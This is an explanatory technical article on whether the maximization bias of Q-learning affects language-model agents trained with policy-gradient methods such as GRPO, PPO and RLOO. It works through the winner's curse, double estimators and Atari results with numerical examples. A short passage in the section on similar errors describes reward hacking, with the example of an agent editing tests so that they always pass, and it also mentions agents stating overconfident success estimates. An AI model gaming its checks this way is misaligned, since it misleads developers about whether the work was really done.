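# Does the maximization bias of Q-learning carry over to language-model agents trained by policy gradients?

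## How language-model agents are trained, and where a value estimate enters

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour. A Q-learning system estimates how much reward each available action will lead to and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates contain errors, the highest one is likely to be too high. Q-learning then uses that estimate as a training target for earlier decisions. Researchers call the resulting tendency to overrate actions maximization bias.

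A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a computer runs the command, the output goes back into the model's text, and the model writes the next command. Developers train the model first to predict text, then to imitate worked examples, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes can be scored. For this last stage, most developers use policy gradients, a family of methods whose update rule does not contain the maximum that causes the bias in Q-learning. However, estimates and scores enter an agent's training and use at other points, and at some of these the system keeps the option with the highest estimate or score.

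The question matters because a party that overrates its prospects may fight when it would do better to settle. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism when both sides do it. Suppose two parties dispute something worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 15. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 35 from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 35. If each believes its chance is 70%, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much. AI agents that bargain, bid or litigate for people could fail to settle for the same reason. This concern applies only if inflated estimates inside a training method lead to inflated judgements by the finished agent, which is an inference.

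### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent reads the error message, opens a file, changes a function, runs the program again and eventually stops. The reward is 1 if the result passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on similar tasks. The agents ran commands on an isolated computer, and hidden tests of the computer's final state determined the reward. Attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns.

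The *state* is all the information the agent has at a given moment, including the task, its earlier commands and their output. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, which here is the language model itself. The *return* is the total reward from some point to the end of the attempt. In this task it is always 0 or 1, because the only reward comes at the end.

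Suppose the agent has just read the error message and has two sensible moves, patching the faulty function or rewriting the whole module. It goes on to pass the tests in 60% of attempts if it patches and 20% if it rewrites. These two figures are *action values*, written Q. An action value is the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. If the policy patches three times in four and rewrites otherwise, the *state value*, written V, is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. An action's *advantage* is its value minus that average, so patching has an advantage of +0.1 and rewriting has one of −0.3.

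These values are unknown during training, so the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts, each scored 0 or 1. A *baseline* is a reference level that the training method subtracts from the return, so that a success counts for more on a task the agent usually fails than on one it usually solves. The state value makes a good baseline, and one way to estimate it is to train a *critic*, a second model (or a second output of the same model) that predicts returns. A critic also makes *bootstrapping* possible, which means using the critic's estimate for a later state as part of the training target for an earlier one. If the critic rates the state after the patch at 0.7, training can pull the estimate for the state before the patch towards 0.7 without waiting for the tests, even if 0.7 is wrong.

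### What counts as an action

The example treats one command as one action. An action could be defined differently, and the definition determines how many options can be compared. This matters because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overshoot by more than the highest of a few.

Wei and colleagues treat the smallest unit, the token, as an action. A token is a word or piece of a word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so such an agent has that many options each time it writes one. If an action is a whole turn, which includes a command and the reasoning before it, there are far too many possible actions to list, and a method can compare only those it has sampled. If an action is a whole attempt, the method compares the attempts that the developer sampled for the same task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026),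 NVIDIA's report on its open agent model, gives 16 attempts per task.

The unit also affects how credit is assigned. A method that scores whole attempts gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour gets as much credit as the decisive edit. A token-level critic can give them different advantages if its predictions are good. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a critic for coding runs of up to 300 turns. The method skips the computer's output, which the model did not write, and carries the estimate from the end of one command to the start of the next. The paper reports that values for whole steps gave worse results than values for tokens.

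### The two update rules

Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in Complex Action Spaces Without Policy Gradients*, set out both families in one notation. In Q-learning, after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The update moves the estimate for the action a small step, of size α, towards the reward plus the highest estimate among all the actions available next, including those the agent does not go on to take. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

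A policy gradient changes the parameters θ of the policy π directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The hat on *A* marks an estimate of the advantage. The update makes the sampled action more probable if it did better than the baseline and less probable if it did worse, in proportion to the difference. Tavakoli and colleagues write the rule with the action value in place of the advantage. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

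In the failing-program example, suppose a run of lucky attempts has raised the estimate for patching to 0.8, when its true value is 0.6. Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions, so it passes 0.8 back to the earlier decision to read the error message, although no next action is worth that much. A policy-gradient method without a critic uses the return of the attempt that ran, which is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 under the current policy. The average of a few attempts can also be too high or too low, but the method does not select the highest estimate and use it to update earlier decisions.

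A method can bootstrap without taking a maximum. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning introduced in 1994, bootstraps from the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its target contains an estimate but no maximum over the alternatives. A policy-gradient method that bootstraps from a critic similarly uses an estimate without a maximum, so using a critic does not by itself cause maximization bias.

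The contrast is also less absolute than the formulas suggest. A policy gradient also moves towards the best action, and Tavakoli and colleagues describe it as a gradual form of maximization. They cite earlier results that connect the solutions of regularized policy gradients (policy gradients with a penalty or bonus added to the objective) to those of action-value learning when the set of actions is small. These results connect only the solutions, so they don't establish how errors behave during learning, which is when maximization bias arises.

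Policy gradients are preferred partly because they need only samples, while finding an exact maximum over every possible command or answer would take too much computation. Tavakoli and colleagues argue that this limit is not inherent to action-value methods, because a system can sample some candidates and take the maximum over those. Their experiments were on simulated physical control, not language, but sampling candidates and keeping the best is also common with language models.

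### Where a score or an estimate enters

Work on language models often uses two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO limits the size of each update and normally uses a critic. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task. The table also shows where else a number can influence what an agent learns or does.

| Point of entry | The number | Its use | Is the highest one chosen? |
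|---|---|---|---|
| Group average in GRPO | Mean reward of several attempts at one task | Baseline | No |
| Critic in PPO | Learned prediction of the return | Baseline and, with bootstrapping, part of the advantage estimate | No |
| Reward model or verifier | Score for a finished attempt | Reward in training | Not in a single step, though training pushes the policy towards high scores |
| Best-of-n | Score for each of n finished candidates | Choice of the candidate to keep | Yes |
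| Value-guided search | Predicted return of unfinished attempts | Choice of the attempts to continue | Usually |

A reward model is a learned scorer, while a verifier checks an answer against a rule or a set of tests. Developers mix the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage that sends each sample to one or the other, depending on the task. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative one. The network that writes the answers also judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring, but the judge and the policy share parameters, so their mistakes may coincide. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending more computation on scoring, using an agent that grades attempts in groups to give more accurate rewards on long tasks.

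Selection can also enter a policy-gradient pipeline without changing the update rule. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies a way to predict a coding attempt's final reward before the attempt ends and to complete selected partial attempts. If a developer used such predictions to decide which attempts to train on, prediction errors would affect the training data. Selection can happen even earlier. For one set of financial research tasks, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a teacher model that writes questions, which NVIDIA filters by voting and by a procedure in which a model picks the best of several candidate answers. The name of the training algorithm is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent's training history includes a maximum over noisy scores.

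### What developers disclose

Early work on training language models from human feedback relied mainly on PPO, and therefore on a critic. Wei and colleagues trace the turn away from critics to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model trained with GRPO. Open-source developers have since largely dropped critics, citing their memory use, the more complex code they require and their unreliable value estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents.

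Technical reports on individual models mostly fit that description. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports an asynchronous form of GRPO, in which training continues while other attempts are still running, and lists software engineering and terminal use among the tasks. Its smaller predecessor had a separate training stage for software repair because those attempts take much longer to generate, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, with the mean reward as the baseline, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

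DeepSeek now adds a step after GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training specialist models for separate domains with GRPO, then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model generates text and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of merger at Xiaomi. Distillation needs no estimate of future reward, but it does copy the specialists' behaviour, presumably including any habits that noise in their training produced.

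The GLM models from Z.AI are the main exception to the move away from critics. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5 learned agent tasks through repeated self-distillation and outcome supervision, and that GLM-5 moved to asynchronous reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues report that the training pipeline for the later GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, used their method, which has a learned critic and draws one attempt per task. The two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.AI, so they were close to the training. They gave up groups of attempts largely because a group has to wait for its slowest attempt, and by then the model has been updated. *SAPO* (2026), a research proposal, goes further and represents the policy, the state value and the action value in one language model. Q-learning maximizes over action values, so how such a system uses them matters more here than their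 presence.

Where these reports name an update rule, it is a policy gradient or a closely related method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the update rules, baselines and selection steps used for their leading closed models, so any conclusion about those agents must assume that their training resembles what other developers have published.

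## What maximization bias is and what it is made of

Maximization bias starts with a statistical effect that also occurs in auctions and business experiments, where people choose the option with the highest estimate.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose two options are both worth 0, and each has an independent estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so its average is 0.5.

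The argument extends to any number of options with any true values. Write $Q_i$ for the true value of option *i* and $\hat{Q}_i$ for its estimate, and assume that every estimate is right on average. Let *b* be the option that is truly best. The highest estimate can't be lower than the estimate for *b*, because *b* is one of the options. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{Q}_i\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}_b\right] = Q_b = \max_i Q_i$$

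The left side is strictly larger whenever some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than *b*.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in the study of business decisions. An older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. Smith and Winkler measured the effect as expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate. If three options are each worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85.

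The excess grows with the noise and the number of options. For equally good options with normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average with two options, 1.16 with five and 2.51 with a hundred. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, because a lucky error is less likely to lift a worse option above the best one. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of their figures because of a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

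*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) shows that the highest of *n* independent estimates exceeds the highest true value by at most $\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}_i)}$ on average, whatever the shape of the noise. It also cites proofs that no unbiased estimator of the highest true value exists in several common situations, so removing the upward bias often introduces a downward one.

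### The four components

The bias in Q-learning has four components. A training or selection method can have some of them without the others.

| Component | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | The selected option's estimate exceeds its true value | Errors in the estimates and a choice of the highest |
| Propagation | The inflated estimate raises the estimates for earlier decisions | Bootstrapping from the selected estimate |
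| Distorted choice | A worse option wins because its estimate is noisier | Options whose estimates differ in reliability |
| Persistence | An error survives because nothing forces a check against new results | Too few new trials of the option concerned |

### Inflation and distorted choice

The highest estimate can be compared with two different true values. One is the value of the best option, and the other is the value of the option that the estimate belongs to. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the two gaps the global and the selective winner's curse. The selective gap is the larger one whenever the choice is wrong, and the difference between the two gaps is the *regret*, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option:

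$$\underbrace{(\hat{Q}_{\text{chosen}} - Q_{\text{chosen}})}_{\text{selective}} - \underbrace{(\hat{Q}_{\text{chosen}} - Q_{\text{best}})}_{\text{global}} = \underbrace{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{chosen}}}_{\text{regret}}$$

Inflation is the selective gap. This is the relevant gap for an agent that acts on its estimate, because the agent receives the value of the option it chose.

Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value. It has one safe option worth 0.2, whose value it knows exactly, and four risky options each worth 0, whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent picks the safe option only if all four risky estimates are below 0.2. Each is below 0.2 with probability 0.655, so all four are with probability 0.655⁴, or about 18%. The agent therefore picks a worse option about 82% of the time.

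A random choice among the five would pick the best option more often, 20% of the time. If the safe option's estimate were as noisy as the others', it would be chosen about 30% of the time. The safe option is chosen less often partly because its estimate is reliable, so it is never too high by chance.

The highest estimate in this example averages 0.55, while the chosen option is worth 0.04 on average, so inflation is 0.51. The global gap is 0.35, because it compares the estimate with the value of the best option, 0.2. The difference between inflation and the global gap, 0.16, is regret.

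Overestimating action values harms the policy only when the errors differ between actions or states. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if every value were too high by the same amount, the order of the actions would stay the same and the policy would be no worse.

### Propagation

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse how the excess affects Q-learning. They considered systems that store action values in an approximate model, such as a neural network, whose outputs deviate somewhat from the values it is meant to represent. Their central lemma concerns a state with *n* equally good actions, whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The average excess in one Q-learning target is then

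$$\gamma c, \qquad \text{where } c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The formula follows from the average position of the highest of *n* random draws. On average, *n* draws divide an interval into *n* + 1 equal parts, so the highest lies *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up. The interval here starts at −ε and has length 2ε, so the highest error averages −ε + 2ε*n*/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to *c*. Q-learning multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ, so the target is too high by γ*c*.

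If the actions are not equally good, the average excess lies between 0 and γ*c*. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be near γ*c* in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and near 0 in games, where few moves are good.

With five actions, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, *c* equals 0.2. Suppose that the five actions are equally good at every step, the final action earns a reward of 1, and the model adds fresh noise at every step. One step before the final action, the true value is 0.9, but the average target is 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08. The next update adds another 0.2 to 1.08 before multiplying by 0.9, and so on.

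| Steps before the final action | True value | Average learned value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.080 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.152 | 0.342 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.217 | 0.488 |
| Very many | near 0 | near 1.8 | near 1.8 |

After *k* steps the excess is *c*(γ + γ² + … + γ*ᵏ*), which approaches γ*c*/(1 − γ) = 1.8. The learned values rise with distance from the reward while the true values fall, so a system choosing between two states would prefer the one farther from the reward. Thrun and Schwartz prove that constant overestimation of this size reverses the order of the values whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + *c*), which is 0.83 here.

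Propagation can therefore cause wrong choices even if the noise is equally large for every action, and on a long path even very small errors can be enough. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that on a 60-step path with five actions and a final reward of 1, the errors must stay below about 0.009, even if the system has already learned all the later values correctly.

They tested the theory on a simulated robot with five possible movements, which earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision. With their most successful model, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the less successful neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no attempt could earn more than 1.

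The lemma assumes independent, uniformly distributed errors, and the results about failure also assume that each action has a predictable outcome. The robot experiment violated many of these assumptions and still showed the effect. Thrun and Schwartz suspected that the effect would extend to related methods, and a later proof covers some methods that train a policy against a critic. Thrun and Schwartz also expected less overestimation when targets include more observed rewards and rely less on estimates.

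Errors that aren't random can also cause maximization bias. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if the errors in a state add up to zero across *m* equally good actions but are not all zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where *C* is the mean squared error. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent. With five actions and a mean squared error of 0.03, the same as for the evenly spread noise above, the excess is at least 0.087.

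In a separate demonstration, they fitted curves to exact values at a few points, so the only errors came from the shape of the curves. Each of ten equally good actions had a different set of points, and the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere.

### Persistence

Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if the system keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, tries each action repeatedly in each state, and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. The maximization bias is then temporary, although it can last long enough to affect which policy a developer ends up with.

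Errors can persist because the model can't represent the true values. Thrun and Schwartz expected a model with a fixed amount of memory to keep some error however long it trained. A model that stored every example could in principle reduce the error to zero.

They can also persist because the system stops collecting the results that would correct them. Suppose the agent from the failing-program example has had bad luck with patching and estimates its value at 0.1, when the true value is 0.6. If it rates rewriting at 0.2 and always takes the action with the highest estimate, it keeps rewriting and gets no new results for patching, so the low estimate can remain indefinitely.

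An overestimate of an action's value is easier to correct, because the agent tries the action and sees what happens. A system that learns only from a fixed store of past attempts can keep using the overestimate, because nobody tries the action again.

### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

The same error causes both the choice of an option and the inflation of its estimate, so one remedy is to choose the option with one set of estimates and value it with another. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed a *double estimator*, which divides the data into two parts and calculates a set of estimates from each, A and B. It finds the option with the highest estimate in A, then takes that option's estimate from B. The option may have had the highest estimate in A by luck, but B's errors are independent of that luck, so B's estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

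The double estimator can still underestimate the best option's value, because set A sometimes picks a worse option and set B then estimates that option's value without bias. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimator's average is never above the highest true value, and is below it whenever set A has some chance of picking a worse option. If all the options are equally good, the estimator is exactly right on average.

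With one safe and four risky options, a second set of equally accurate estimates would average 0.04 for the chosen option. This matches the option's true average value, so the inflation disappears, but the agent still chooses wrongly 82% of the time. If the second set comes from splitting the same data in half, the standard deviation of each risky estimate rises to about 0.71, and the agent chooses wrongly about 86% of the time.

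Berman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated business experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting, which also selects with one part of the data and evaluates with another, gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were similar. Uncorrected averages were better for choosing the treatment because they use all the data.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment that can improve the choice itself. It pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected before seeing the data, and pulls noisier estimates further. Suppose the analyst expected values around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A risky option would then need a raw estimate above 1.45 to beat the safe one, and a worse option would win less than 1% of the time. The improvement depends on the analyst having reasonable expectations and knowing how noisy each estimate is.

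Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to training. The system keeps two tables of action values and uses each new experience to update one of them, chosen at random. When it updates table A, the rule is

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B(s',a^*) - Q_A(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')$$

*a\** is the action with the highest value in A for the next state, and the update uses B's value for that action. When the system updates B, the tables swap roles. The system can use both tables to choose its next action, and van Hasselt used their average in his experiments. He proved that both tables converge to the optimal values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

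### Results on Atari games

DQN, a 2015 system that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, learned to play many Atari video games as well as people do. To make training more stable, it calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces at regular intervals. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as a second estimator in Double DQN, where the current network chooses the next action and the older copy evaluates it.

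"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared the values that DQN and Double DQN predicted with the discounted returns that their final policies earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates rose to extreme levels and its scores fell at the same time. Double DQN's estimates were closer to the actual returns, and its training was more stable.

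Scores also improved overall. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the training target and kept settings that other researchers had tuned for DQN, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of the change. But DQN already played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, and Double DQN did worse in several games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

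The older copy comes from the same network, so it is not an independent estimator. Right after each replacement, the two networks are identical and Double DQN works like ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced the overestimation further by replacing the copy less often.

Deep Double Q-learning, introduced in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), follows the original Double Q-learning design by training two sets of action values that supply each other's targets. One version uses two separate networks, and the other uses one network with two output layers. Across 57 Atari games, both versions scored better overall than Double DQN and overestimated less in most games. The version with separate networks mostly underestimated.

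Making the estimators more independent reduced the overestimation but eventually damaged performance. In tests on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set of action values its own store of experience, so that no experience trained both. The single network with two outputs played about as well as before, but the separate networks played much worse in nearly every game. In another test with twice as many updates, the separate networks' estimates in one game fell without limit.

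Nagarajan and colleagues say their results do not show that lower overestimation caused the better scores. Changing a training target also changes how stable training is, and the same caution applies to the earlier Atari results. The timing in Asterix and Wizard of Wor supports a causal link in those games. Across all the games, the evidence that overestimation occurs is much stronger than the evidence for how much it harms play.

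### Similar errors with other causes

The double estimator works only if its second set of estimates is right on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what happens when misspecification makes those estimates wrong on average. A misspecified model can't represent the true relationship however much data it has.

In their simplest example, the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, then drops steeply to 0 at the maximum dose. Suppose the outcome peaks at 1 when the dose is 90% of the maximum. A single straight line fitted through the origin is accurate over most of the range. The line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts an outcome of 0.95, but the true outcome there is 0. With unlimited data, fitting a second model to a separate sample gives the same line and the same false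 prediction.

Bastani and colleagues construct another example in which the model can represent the truth but includes regularization, a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. The penalty produces nearly the same error in every sample, so splitting the data fails here too. This error shrinks toward zero as the data grows without limit, provided the penalty does too.

They then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, with employment outcomes designed so that no assignment could do better than chance. Evaluations based on predictive models still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues call these cases the winner's curse, because the optimizer picks options whose value the model overestimates. The errors have different causes, and refitting the model to new data can help tell them apart. Errors due to random noise change after refitting, while errors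 due to misspecification stay about the same.

Extrapolation is another source of error. A neural network assigns a value to every action, including actions absent from its training data, and its values for those unseen actions can be far too high or too low. Taking the maximum turns these errors into an upward bias because it favours actions whose values are too high. A critic that only evaluates actions the policy has taken can also be inaccurate, but its estimates don't pass through a maximum that favours overestimates.

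An exploration bonus deliberately overrates actions that a system has rarely tried, so that the system tries them and learns more. Van Hasselt and colleagues contrast this with the overestimation in Q-learning, which appears only after an update, when the value seems certain. They add that this overestimation, unlike a deliberate bonus, can hinder learning the best policy.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. If the agent in the failing-program example could edit the tests so that they always passed, it would receive a reward of 1. An estimate of 1 for that action would be accurate, so the fault would lie in the reward, and a better estimate would not help.

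An agent can also overstate its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 90% sure a repair will work. The model generates that figure as text, so it need not come from an action value. An agent trained with GRPO, which has no critic, can produce it just as easily. This overconfidence could come from overconfident examples in the training text or from a reward model that prefers confident answers.

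## Policy gradients without a learned critic

GRPO's update rule does not take a maximum over noisy estimates or reuse estimates as training targets, which is a reason to think that maximization bias does not carry over.

The argument holds exactly for one update of a simplified method, but developers often update several times on the same attempts and rescale the rewards within each group. Repeated updates bring back a weak, temporary form of inflation. Rescaling can make a model's probability forecasts badly overconfident, for a reason unrelated to maximization.

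### Why the baseline can be wrong

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses the return itself, without a baseline. Its average update is the gradient of the expected return, which is the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest. Subtracting a baseline *b* leaves this average unchanged if *b* does not depend on the sampled action. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

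$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The baseline can move outside the sum over actions only because it is the same for every action. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is 0.

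The proof holds even if *b* is inaccurate. In the failing-program example, the agent patches with probability 0.75 and otherwise rewrites. Patching succeeds 60% of the time and rewriting 20%. Suppose the probability of patching is a logistic function of a single parameter θ, so raising θ makes patching more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.25 for patching and −0.75 for rewriting.

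| Baseline | Average update to θ | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.075 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 (the true state value) | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 (much too high) | 0.075 | 0.081 |

With a baseline of 0.8, both actions have negative advantages on average. The advantage of rewriting is more negative, so the policy still moves towards patching at the same average rate: 0.75 × (−0.2) × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.6) × (−0.75) = 0.075. Using an inflated value as the baseline makes the updates noisier but does not bias them.

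### The five equal actions again

In the earlier example of five equally good actions, errors spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 made the highest estimate 0.2 too high on average. Now suppose a policy gradient method learns the same task, the policy chooses each action equally often, and the errors are random variation in the observed rewards.

The policy samples one action before the algorithm receives its return. The choice therefore can't favour errors that make the return too high, and the average error is 0. Earlier decisions use the same observed return, discounted once for each step. If every later step adds its own error, those errors also average 0.

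| Steps before the final action | True value | Average Q-learning value | Average return in a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.080 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.152 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.217 | 0.729 |

All five actions have a true advantage of 0, and their estimated advantages also average 0, so the policy does not change on average. Any single update still changes it, because a single return has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

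Some attempts within a group are also luckier than others. If a group contains one attempt at each action, the luckiest attempt's return is 0.2 too high on average, and the policy gradient makes that action more probable. But the advantages in the group add up to 0, so the unlucky actions become less probable by a matching amount, and a different action is likely to be lucky in the next group. The method never records the luckiest return as the value of the state.

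Complete returns avoid errors from bootstrapping, but they are noisier. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this trade-off. It compared PPO with GRPO and several other methods without critics on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated body run. PPO did substantially better on every task except pole balancing, which is short and simple. The comparison may understate what GRPO can do with language models, because the groups contained episodes from parallel simulations, whereas a language model's group contains attempts at one prompt.

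### How the group methods estimate an advantage

GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the attempt being evaluated, so the baseline depends on the sampled action and the proof above doesn't cover it. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) avoids the problem by comparing each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the others.

The difference turns out to be only one of scale. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, separating an attempt's own reward from the rest gives

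$$r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j \;=\; \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\right)$$

The left side is GRPO's advantage before rescaling, and the bracket on the right is RLOO's. For this reason, *Le Critique* (2026) calls GRPO's baseline technically biased but not too problematic. With 16 attempts, every update is 15/16 of the size it would be with RLOO's advantage, and a slightly larger step size would cancel the difference.

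The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Dividing by length penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, which can encourage long answers. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes both divisions.

| Method | Advantage estimate for attempt *i* | Average update |
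|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Reward | The true gradient |
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean of the other attempts | The true gradient |
| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus the group mean | (*G* − 1)/*G* times the true gradient |
| GRPO | Reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | Reweighted, sometimes towards a different goal |

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) give another way to see why the group mean causes no upward bias. They prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO's update, without the divisions, is an average over all pairs of attempts in the group. Each pair contributes half the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A pair pushes the policy the wrong way if the worse attempt gets the higher reward by luck, but every pair counts equally, and the update averaged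 over possible groups is the true gradient.

They also compare the group mean with an ideal baseline, the true state value. The extra squared error from using the group mean shrinks as 1/*G*², while the main part of the error shrinks as 1/*G*. They consider the extra error negligible at *G* = 64 attempts per prompt, the number DeepSeek used when it introduced GRPO. Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation and the reuse of attempts, which need separate treatment.

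### Several updates on one batch

Developers often make more than one update from each batch of attempts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the standard practice of splitting a large batch into parts and making one update from each, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives four as a typical number of updates. Each attempt then contributes to only one update, although the policy has changed since the attempt. A developer can also go through the whole batch several times, as in the PPO procedure described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). These repeated passes can fit the policy to chance results in particular attempts.

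To allow for the change in the policy, the update multiplies each result by the action's new probability divided by its old one. The batch then provides an estimate of how well any new policy π would do:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)}\,R_i$$

This estimate is right on average for a policy chosen before seeing the batch. But training searches for the policy with the highest estimate on the same attempts, so that policy's estimate tends to be too high, which is an example of the winner's curse.

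Suppose a batch contains one attempt at each of the five actions, all worth 1. The old policy gave each action a probability of 0.2, so the estimate is the sum of the returns weighted by the new probabilities. Unlimited training on this batch would put all the probability on the action that happened to get the highest return. Across such batches, the estimate would then average 1.2, which exceeds the true value by 0.2, as a Q-learning target does before discounting.

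However, later updates do not use the inflated figure of 1.2. Training discards the batch and collects new attempts from the new policy. Their returns average 1, because the preferred action was never worth more, and the new group mean becomes the baseline. Of the four components, this case therefore has inflation but not propagation.

The change to the policy does persist. If the actions had differed in value, the policy might now favour a worse one, and such shifts can build up over many updates. New attempts also can't correct a faulty test, because its error is the same in every batch.

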